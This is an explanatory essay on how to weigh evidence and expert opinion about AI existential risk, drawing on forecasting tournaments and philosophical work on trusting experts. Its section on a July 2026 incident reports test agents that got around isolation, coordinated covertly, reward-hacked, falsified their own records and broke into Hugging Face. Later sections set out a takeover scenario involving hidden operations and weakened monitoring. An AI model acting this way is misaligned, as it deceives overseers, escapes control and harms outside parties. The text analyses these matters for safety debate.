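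Believers can fairly say that AI has outgrown one of the main tests of its abilities, though sceptics can fairly reply that the test is mostly about software. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR also timed most of the tasks by having contractors complete them, so the test can include little work that no human can do. It can therefore show AI approaching or passing skilled people at certain tasks, but not how close anyone is to a superintelligence.

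Much of the public argument about step one doesn't use measurements. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is many technical innovations away. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has announced that "Superintelligence is arriving." Newport could make his claim easier to check by naming a missing innovation and something AI won't be able to do without it, and Wang could make his easier to check by giving a date and a test for whether superintelligence has arrived.

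### What happened in July 2026

The most discussed recent evidence on the other three steps comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

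OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI says none of this improved their scores, because its scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat.

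On step two, the incident is evidence that current systems can pursue an aim for days and divide up the work. DT Next's *AI hype* objects that such systems have only the goals people give them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar objection in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

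She may be right about OpenAI's interests, but step two depends on a weaker claim than the one she denies. Bentham's Bulldog requires only that a system can plan over a long period towards some aim, wherever the aim came from. In this incident, the aim came from the test. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. But a few days is not very long. The incident is compatible with the view of a commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom*, who expects AI to work for weeks or months without human checks but doubts that it will acquire long-term goals unrelated to what people want.

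### Whether the agents were misaligned

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and identifies four patterns in it: reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the cheating. This is evidence for part of step three, because it shows that training can strengthen behaviour that developers do not want, in a system far weaker than a superintelligence.

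Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A sceptic can answer that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. If developers give a system impossible tasks, reward it for passing and offer it no way to give up, they should expect cheating. Reward hacking is also old. OpenAI cites a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

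To choose between these readings, a reader would want to know how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. All three questions were outside the scope of the investigation, for which Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to study such causes and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

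The investigators also had trouble with the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

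The evidence for step three is mostly records of what systems did and how they reasoned. If more capable systems can falsify those records more skilfully, and people need AI to read them, misalignment may become harder to check as it becomes more dangerous.

### How quickly people noticed

Step four is about whether people could stop a misaligned system. The July agents were much weaker than the ones in the argument, but how people responded to them is still some evidence. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to clear the board, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Axios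 quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes this as a serious warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario she fears, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while people hand over more and more work to them. Eventually governments and armies depend on the same systems. She notes that the July agents hardly tried to hide from humans, and she worries that later ones will.

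The 50% is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure how far along such a route the world is. Breaking into a company is also very different from disempowering humanity. One commenter listed possible means of takeover, such as advanced nanotechnology and a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. Cotra's route begins without any of them, but it requires people to keep trusting the compromised systems for a long time.

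In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the same events as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. They say that known control methods would have prevented the incident. These methods, such as isolation and monitoring, can limit a system whatever its goals are. They think extra money is likely to do more good if spent on control than on alignment. By contrast, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for thinking that its problem is mostly prosaic.

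If known methods would have worked, that is reassuring about the methods, but it is worrying that the company did not use them. The failure therefore supports the political part of step three, that humans may fail to apply a safeguard they already have. Kapoor and Narayanan concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

All this evidence comes from systems that people could still switch off. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with such systems does not carry over to a superintelligence, because developers can correct a weak system many times, but the first one strong enough to overpower them has to be safe already.

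In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book lacks the wealth of evidence they expected from its title. They argue that developers have made models safer step by step, from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They also reject the comparison with natural selection, because gradient descent adjusts a network directly, whereas evolution could only select among whole genomes. Defenders of the book can accept the progress in safety and still object that it was made on systems that could not have taken over. In the parachute example, the sandbag tests are useful evidence if a person falls in much the same way. The two sides disagree about how similar the last test, with a system that could take over, is to the earlier ones.

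Bayes' rule makes part of this disagreement more exact. Suppose an aligned system always passes a certain safety test. If a misaligned system would pass 90% of the time, because misbehaving while it is weak gains it nothing, then a pass multiplies the odds that the system is aligned by only about 1.1. If a misaligned system would pass only half the time, a pass doubles the odds. If the system can recognise tests, further passes add little evidence because the results are not independent.

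So it matters how often a misaligned system would reveal its misalignment before it became dangerous. The July agents did so conspicuously, which supports the gradualists. But those agents had been trying to fool a scorer, and the public hears only about systems that someone caught.

*The Problem*, a LessWrong post, claims that once AI can do something at all, it often becomes vastly better than humans at it very soon afterwards. That would leave little time to learn from systems of roughly human ability. A commenter replied that this seemed false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and true of Go only if "doing Go at all" meant beating a top professional. Someone who otherwise defended the post agreed that the wording was hyperbolic. If AI moved slowly through the human range, people would have more chances to discover whether their methods still work, but those methods could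 still fail once AI surpassed humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor are gradualists for broader reasons. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate species. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because people and institutions adopt technology slowly, and they expect people to remain in control.

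In their September 2026 update, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The first mistake matters more here, because a slow public rollout gives society time to adapt only if the dangers don't appear before it, and the July attack by agents happened during a test. Their broader claim about slow effects on society may still be right, since that attack is weak evidence of how fast hospitals or factories adopt AI.

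### The charge of unfalsifiability

Marc Andreessen has criticized the case for existential risk as unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. This is partly true of the conclusion. "A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone" predicts nothing about a world without one, and "AI will kill everyone eventually" gives no date by which it should happen.

If estimates of the chance of AI doom come with a deadline, people can test high estimates by waiting, but can hardly test low ones. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of doom with John Graunt's work in 1662. Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before they were six, and anyone could repeat the sums. Nobody can check an estimate of doom this way, because there is no comparable set of civilisations to count. According to the same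 essay, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at roughly 95% or more, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. If 95% and 15% applied to the same deadline, survival would be 17 times as probable on the lower estimate (0.85 / 0.05). But survival would be only about 1.2 times as probable on an estimate of 1% as on one of 15%, so surviving would barely help people choose between those two.

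The separate steps of the argument are easier to test than the whole. Several pessimists predicted that AI would become general and able to act on its own, when many others expected narrow tools, and those predictions could have turned out wrong. But some people who expected a good outcome also predicted capable agents, so these predictions can't show which group is right about the risk.

Barnett complained that researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, rarely predict anything new about the time before the disaster. In an exchange on LessWrong, a defender compared them to someone who warns that a fire will kill the dog. The warning can be tested against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that it will burn hotter and somehow spare the dog. The defender concluded that two theories that make the same predictions are equally unfalsifiable. *Falsifiability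 is not symmetric* replies with three theories about the sky. The first implies that it is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Observing the sky's colour could falsify either of the first two theories, but not the third.

Both are right, because they use the word differently. The defender is asking whether evidence could favour one theory over another, and the reply asks whether a theory forbids anything. Pessimists move towards the third theory if they treat misbehaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as proof of successful pretence. Probability theory does not allow both to raise their credence, because the credence they have before looking must be the average of the ones they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

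P(doom) = P(doom/incident) × P(incident) + P(doom/no incident) × P(no incident)

Suppose someone's estimate was 10%, they thought there was a 20% chance of an incident like July's in 2026, and they raised their estimate to 15% when it happened. If it had not happened, they should have lowered their estimate to 8.75%. Anyone who would have kept it at 10% or raised it was not treating the incident consistently as evidence.

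Sceptics have to follow the same rule. If they count a visible and fairly harmless incident as support for the continuity hypothesis, they must count some other result, such as serious harm without warning, against it. Critics also can't decisively refute the claim that people will always notice in time until it is too late.

So Andreessen has a good objection to anyone who is very confident of doom and will not say what would lower that confidence. The objection is weaker against someone who thinks the chance is 6%. A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, and his own confidence that there will be no disaster is no easier to test.

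### Saying in advance what would count

Both sides can still commit to how they will judge the evidence before it arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has done something like this for warning signs. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five levels. Level 0 is normal operation, and Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. The institute's later *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places a group of incidents at Level 2, and readers can check that judgement against the definitions because the institute published them first. The levels do not include the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, so a believer and a sceptic could agree on "Level 2" and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

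Cotra has made a forecast that is closer to being testable. At the end of August 2026, she said that in six months the best agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. To check this around the end of February 2027, outside evaluators could build a sealed imitation of a company's systems and see whether agents can do it there. The evaluators would have to agree beforehand on what counts as "lasting" and "hidden". If "probably" means 70% and a sceptic says 20%, success would be 3.5 times as probable on Cotra's view as on the sceptic's, and failure would be about 2.7 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Cotra's. Either result would therefore be evidence about what agents can do. Whether they would try it without being asked belongs to step three and would need a different test.

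Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. Using the same sort of test, they could predict that agents will escape from properly protected systems no more often in 2028 than in 2026, despite being more capable. They could also predict that no AI agent will do, say, a billion dollars of damage unless the public has known of smaller incidents of the same kind for at least six months. A single disaster of that size without that warning would refute the second prediction, and almost everyone would survive, so people could still check it.

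For step three, developers could train one model to stop cheating, use the same method on a more capable one, and let outsiders test the second model in situations the developers have never seen. A gradualist should expect the method to keep working, perhaps after some repairs. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could predict that cheating will decline where the developers look for it and persist elsewhere. If cheating declined everywhere through several generations of models, that person should become less worried, though perhaps only slightly, since none of those models could have taken over. They should say before seeing the results how much such a decline would reassure them.

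## Relying on other people's judgement

Few people will run such a test or have the training to interpret one. Most will ask someone who has studied the subject, as they ask a doctor when they are ill. But people who have studied AI risk closely can disagree about its size by a factor of more than a hundred, so a newcomer who wants to defer to them has to decide which ones to believe.

### How a novice can choose

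Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and who doesn't know enough to judge the subject directly. Goldman, a philosopher, lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what other experts think of them
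- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can watch how two experts argue with each other. Goldman thinks that if one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He gives less weight to speed and polish, because debaters can learn those without knowing the subject.

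On AI risk, this test seldom favours either side, because both have an answer to nearly every objection. Soares objected to Carlsmith's method, and Carlsmith replied. Belrose and Pope criticised the counting argument, and its defenders repaired it. One side eventually has the last word, but that may only mean that the other was busy with other work.

Credentials don't show which side to trust either. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton think AI might destroy humanity, while LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. Goldman treats a credential as other experts' statement that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The award is excellent evidence that all three understand neural networks, but not that they can predict how firms and governments will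 behave.

Some philosophers are more pessimistic than Goldman. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether a novice can reliably get from doubt to a better-justified belief in this way. Goldman himself calls his conclusion mixed and says the novice's position is often daunting.

### Who keeps listening

People who worry about AI risk often say that most of those who have studied the arguments in depth accept them. The economist Philip Trammell explained how this could be true even if the arguments were bad. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his explanation at length.

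In Trammell's model, people now and then meet an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem to a person depends on two things:

perceived strength = true strength + random error

People's errors in judging an argument average out to zero, but some people will find it much better than it is, and others much worse. Those who find the first round of arguments unconvincing stop listening. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to go on.

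Suppose 1,000 people hear a worthless argument in three rounds. In each round, half of those listening, by chance, find it unconvincing and leave, so 500 remain after the first round, 250 after the second and 125 after the third. Those 125 have found the argument convincing three times. They know it better than anyone who left, and they can truthfully say that everyone who stayed this far agrees with them. If all 1,000 had been required to hear all three rounds, and had judged each in the same way, 875 would have rejected at least one round.

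Now suppose that the argument is good, and 80% of listeners stay at each round. This time 512 people remain, and they are also unanimous. A visitor who meets only the people who remain can't tell which of the two situations they are in. The visitor would need to know how many people started, and nobody records those who read one essay about AI and lost interest.

Trammell adds that people reject a long argument at different steps. If an argument has ten steps and each person has a 10% chance of rejecting any given one, only about 35% of people will accept all ten, although 90% will accept each one. Believers can therefore show any sceptic's objection to a crowd and find that nearly everyone thinks the sceptic is wrong about that step, even though most of the crowd would reject the argument as a whole.

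The same filter works on reassuring arguments. Anyone who has read three books about why AI is overhyped probably liked the first two.

The LessWrong user Raemon replied to Noosphere89 that what matters is how well critics engage. For some time he had held off accepting the case for AI risk, because he could imagine clever people convincing him of it even if it were false. This is close to Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness. Over four years he read critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and thought they missed the main points. That made him take the critics' opinion less seriously and the risk more seriously. He has since seen critics who address most of the real points, though they haven't persuaded him that the risk is small.

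Raemon is right that bad criticism can be evidence for an argument, but how much depends on who writes the criticism. Suppose that if the case for AI risk is sound, there is a 90% chance that all the published objections will be poor. If the case is unsound and able critics have studied it for years, that chance might be only 10%, so finding only poor objections would multiply the odds that the case is sound by 9. But if most able critics left after the first round, the chance might be 50% even for an unsound case, and the odds would be multiplied by only 1.8. Noosphere89 similarly argues that poor engagement is some evidence, but not much, because the filter on who engages is so strong and so hard to remove.

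Another commenter, 1a3orn, suggested that a movement could benefit from being off-putting. If its early material is bad or its leaders are rude, most potential critics will leave before they reach the later material, and believers will notice that nobody has refuted it. He compared this to email frauds that mention Nigeria so that only the most trusting people reply. He thought this could happen without anyone planning it, because groups with this structure would survive better.

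### A critic who stayed

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, stayed in the debate long enough to re-examine its early arguments. He set out his doubts in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, and in a long interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020. He worked on the effects of AI and thought the subject deserved more attention and money, so he had no wish to dismiss it.

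Garfinkel concentrated on what he called the classic arguments, mainly those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and found several steps weak. These arguments tend to rely on the assumption that AI will jump quickly from modest abilities to ones far beyond those of humans, which would leave no time to learn from weaker systems. He thought the reasons for expecting such a jump were weak. If progress is gradual, people should see smaller versions of the problem first and have some chance to fix them.

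Garfinkel also objected that the classic arguments treat a system's abilities and goals separately, as if engineers would first build a brilliant machine and then have to find the right goal for it. In machine learning, developers usually improve the two together. For example, a cleaning robot that throws away its owner's letters can't yet clean a house properly, and its makers will keep training it until it can. Like Belrose and Pope after him, Garfinkel also thought that the number of possible dangerous designs is little evidence of which designs engineers will produce.

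These objections are not obscure, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been out for four years when Garfinkel gave his talk. His explanation for the lack of earlier scrutiny resembles Trammell's model. People who found the arguments weak generally moved on to other things and had little reason to spend months on a rebuttal, while those who found them strong wanted to work on the problem. Many others assumed that someone had already checked the arguments. Some researchers had also come to worry for different reasons, which they had not fully written up, so a critic of the published arguments could end up attacking a position few people in the field still held.

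The main answer to Garfinkel was that newer arguments don't depend on the weak steps. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people want. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, addressed the point about goals and abilities. A system could learn a goal of its own that happens to produce good behaviour in training, so the robot that cleans the house perfectly might still have a different goal. Garfinkel took these arguments seriously but thought they needed much more examination than they had received.

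People who replace their reasons for believing in AI existential risk but keep the belief may have found several independent arguments for it, or they may have been attached to it all along. One way to tell is to ask whether they became less confident when they gave up the old reasons. If someone put the risk at 30% because they expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and still puts it at 30% now that they no longer expect one, then either that expectation never affected their estimate or the new argument happens to be exactly as strong as the old one.

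### Paying people to hear the other side

Trammell's model suggests an experiment in which people are stopped from dropping out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people make predictions, has come close to running it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about the near future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the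 other to change its forecasts much, and at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Scott Alexander suspected that many of the participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent on AI and a dozen other questions was not enough. Other readers suspected that the AI experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

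The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, who had given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament and explained themselves well, and eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers.

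| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
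| AI has a very bad outcome for humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

After two months, the groups' medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them were responding to the news rather than to the sceptics. They said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

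Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics knew that the concerned group expected AIs with different goals to adopt the same dangerous means, and thought alignment was technically hard. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it very difficult to kill literally everyone, and distrusted long chains of theory. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Still, these 22 people understood the argument very well, and that hardly helped them agree on whether it was right.

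The table shows more clearly where the two groups differ. Both expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work this century, and they roughly agreed on whether it would eventually go badly. Concerned participants expected the trouble before 2100, while sceptics spread it over a thousand years. The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

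### Questions that might settle it

Much of the work in those eight weeks went into finding questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on several dozen. For each of these, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated how high each participant should put the risk if the event did not happen, using the rule that a person's current credence should equal the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is.

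For a concerned participant who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 25%, a fairly informative question might be about an event they consider 20% likely. If the event happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. For a sceptic at 1%, an equally informative event might raise the estimate to 3.37% or lower it to 0.41%. At least half of the people in each group had a question about as informative as this, but even these questions were only 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

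One of the best questions for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned group would become a little less worried if years passed without one. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

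Most of the other good questions were useful to only one group. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that harmed people in pursuit of power. Short-term economic effects, which come up constantly in public debate, were not very informative for either group. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

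A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate is therefore predicting that almost nothing will change it. It would be worth asking the same eleven sceptics whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 changed their estimates.

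The experiment is a limited test of Trammell's model. It had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Sceptics who had already kept their view through a tournament were likely to keep it again. A better test would choose people at random, pay them to listen to both sides, and record what they concluded. It is also unsurprising that opponents failed to convince each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their intellectual opponents on various subjects. Only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while another 41% said it was complicated.

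### Forecasts that have come due

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people can't check the calculation today, but on the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. If many of someone's predictions like this come true, a novice can tell that the person knows something, without learning astronomy.

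Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three other tests. Across the four tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

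For each of the four results, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. The combined ratio might be little more than the ratio for a single result, because all four depend largely on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would have missed on all of them. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress.

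On other subjects, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Technology experts may generally predict that their technology will arrive early, and AI may be a field where that prediction was right. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending the existing trend.

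The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI, with similar results. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Under a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert now expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

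Some forecasters have judged the pace of AI progress better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different survey, in which the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, respondents expected a score of 40% and the best system got 40.7%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

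All this gives a novice some evidence about whom to trust on the speed of AI progress, but very little about whom to trust on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. This makes sense, because someone could predict every test score for ten years and still be wrong about whether training gives a superintelligence safe goals. And unlike with the eclipse, nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction.

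### Who gains from which answer

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, but when drug companies paid, only 5% did. Such a difference can arise without anyone lying, because people with an interest in an answer can choose questions and interpret ambiguous results in ways that favour it.

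When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, the warning seems to go against the company's interest, like a drug company's report that its own drug is poisonous, but it also advertises how powerful the product will be. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. This gap could arise because the leaders are exaggerating or because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. The panel's record of underestimating AI makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

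Sceptics have interests too. Investors such as Marc Andreessen stand to make more money if governments leave AI alone. Researchers whose careers depend on building AI have reason to hope that it is safe, just as those who work on preventing a catastrophe have reason to think that one is possible. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, including Carlsmith's report, paid for the experiment with the 22 forecasters. Its staff also recommended many of the concerned forecasters. But the project paid the sceptics by the hour too, and they kept their opinions, so the money didn't simply buy agreement.

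Peers may influence people's views more than money does. Rosenberg and colleagues found that people expected to change their minds if their peers did. They think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new information, but they could not rule out ordinary conformity.

Goldman advises trusting the expert who has no conflict of interest, which works only when there is such an expert. *Living with Ignorance* considers what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is often our situation. On AI risk, it may help to look for statements that are awkward for the speaker to make. LeCun's next dismissal of the danger and Yudkowsky's next warning will be almost no evidence, since each would say the same thing regardless of recent events. We learn more from the fact that Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect people to stay in control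 of AI, admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, or that Lifland moved his forecast to a later date after critics found mistakes in it.

### When agreement is evidence

It would be simpler to count heads, but Goldman shows with Bayes' rule why this can mislead. Suppose that two experts, A and B, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is the product of two ratios:

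- P(A believes it / it is true) ÷ P(A believes it / it is false)
- P(B believes it / A believes it and it is true) ÷ P(B believes it / A believes it and it is false)

If B believes whatever A does, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so B's agreement adds no evidence. For the same reason, a guru with a thousand obedient followers is still only one source. The ratio is also 1 if B adopts 80% of A's opinions but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones, because both probabilities are then 0.8.

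B's agreement adds evidence if B would sometimes have noticed that A was wrong. Suppose that A's opinion has a ratio of 3, meaning that A is three times as likely to hold it if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose also that B, after checking A's reasoning, would agree 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% if it were false. B's agreement then doubles the ratio to 6. A novice who started at 5% should go up to about 14% on hearing A alone, and to about 24% on hearing both.

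In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. It could fail, for example, because followers choose whom to follow. If several careful people compared the available gurus and all picked the same one, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat everything he says. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully they chose.

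Many people who worry about AI got their concerns from Bostrom's book or Yudkowsky's essays, and many who don't worry are repeating a few remarks by well-known sceptics. A letter with a thousand signatures from either group may therefore represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Trammell's filter adds to the problem, because the people who remain in a field can all have thought for themselves and still share the error that led them to stay. Garfinkel's support for work on AI risk should count for more than most people's, because he had looked for faults in the arguments and found some.

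Independence also explains when a group's combined forecast is more accurate than its members' own. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's forecasts were too high and others' too low. Taking the median did not correct errors that everyone shared, such as the belief that a gold medal in mathematics was years away.

A reader who trusts both sides equally still has to decide how to combine their estimates. The two groups of eleven finished at 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average, about 10%, suits a reader who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. A reader who thinks both groups are trying to read the same evidence and have erred by similar factors in opposite directions should use the geometric mean of the odds instead. This means multiplying the two groups' odds together and taking the square root, which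 gives a probability of about 1.7%.
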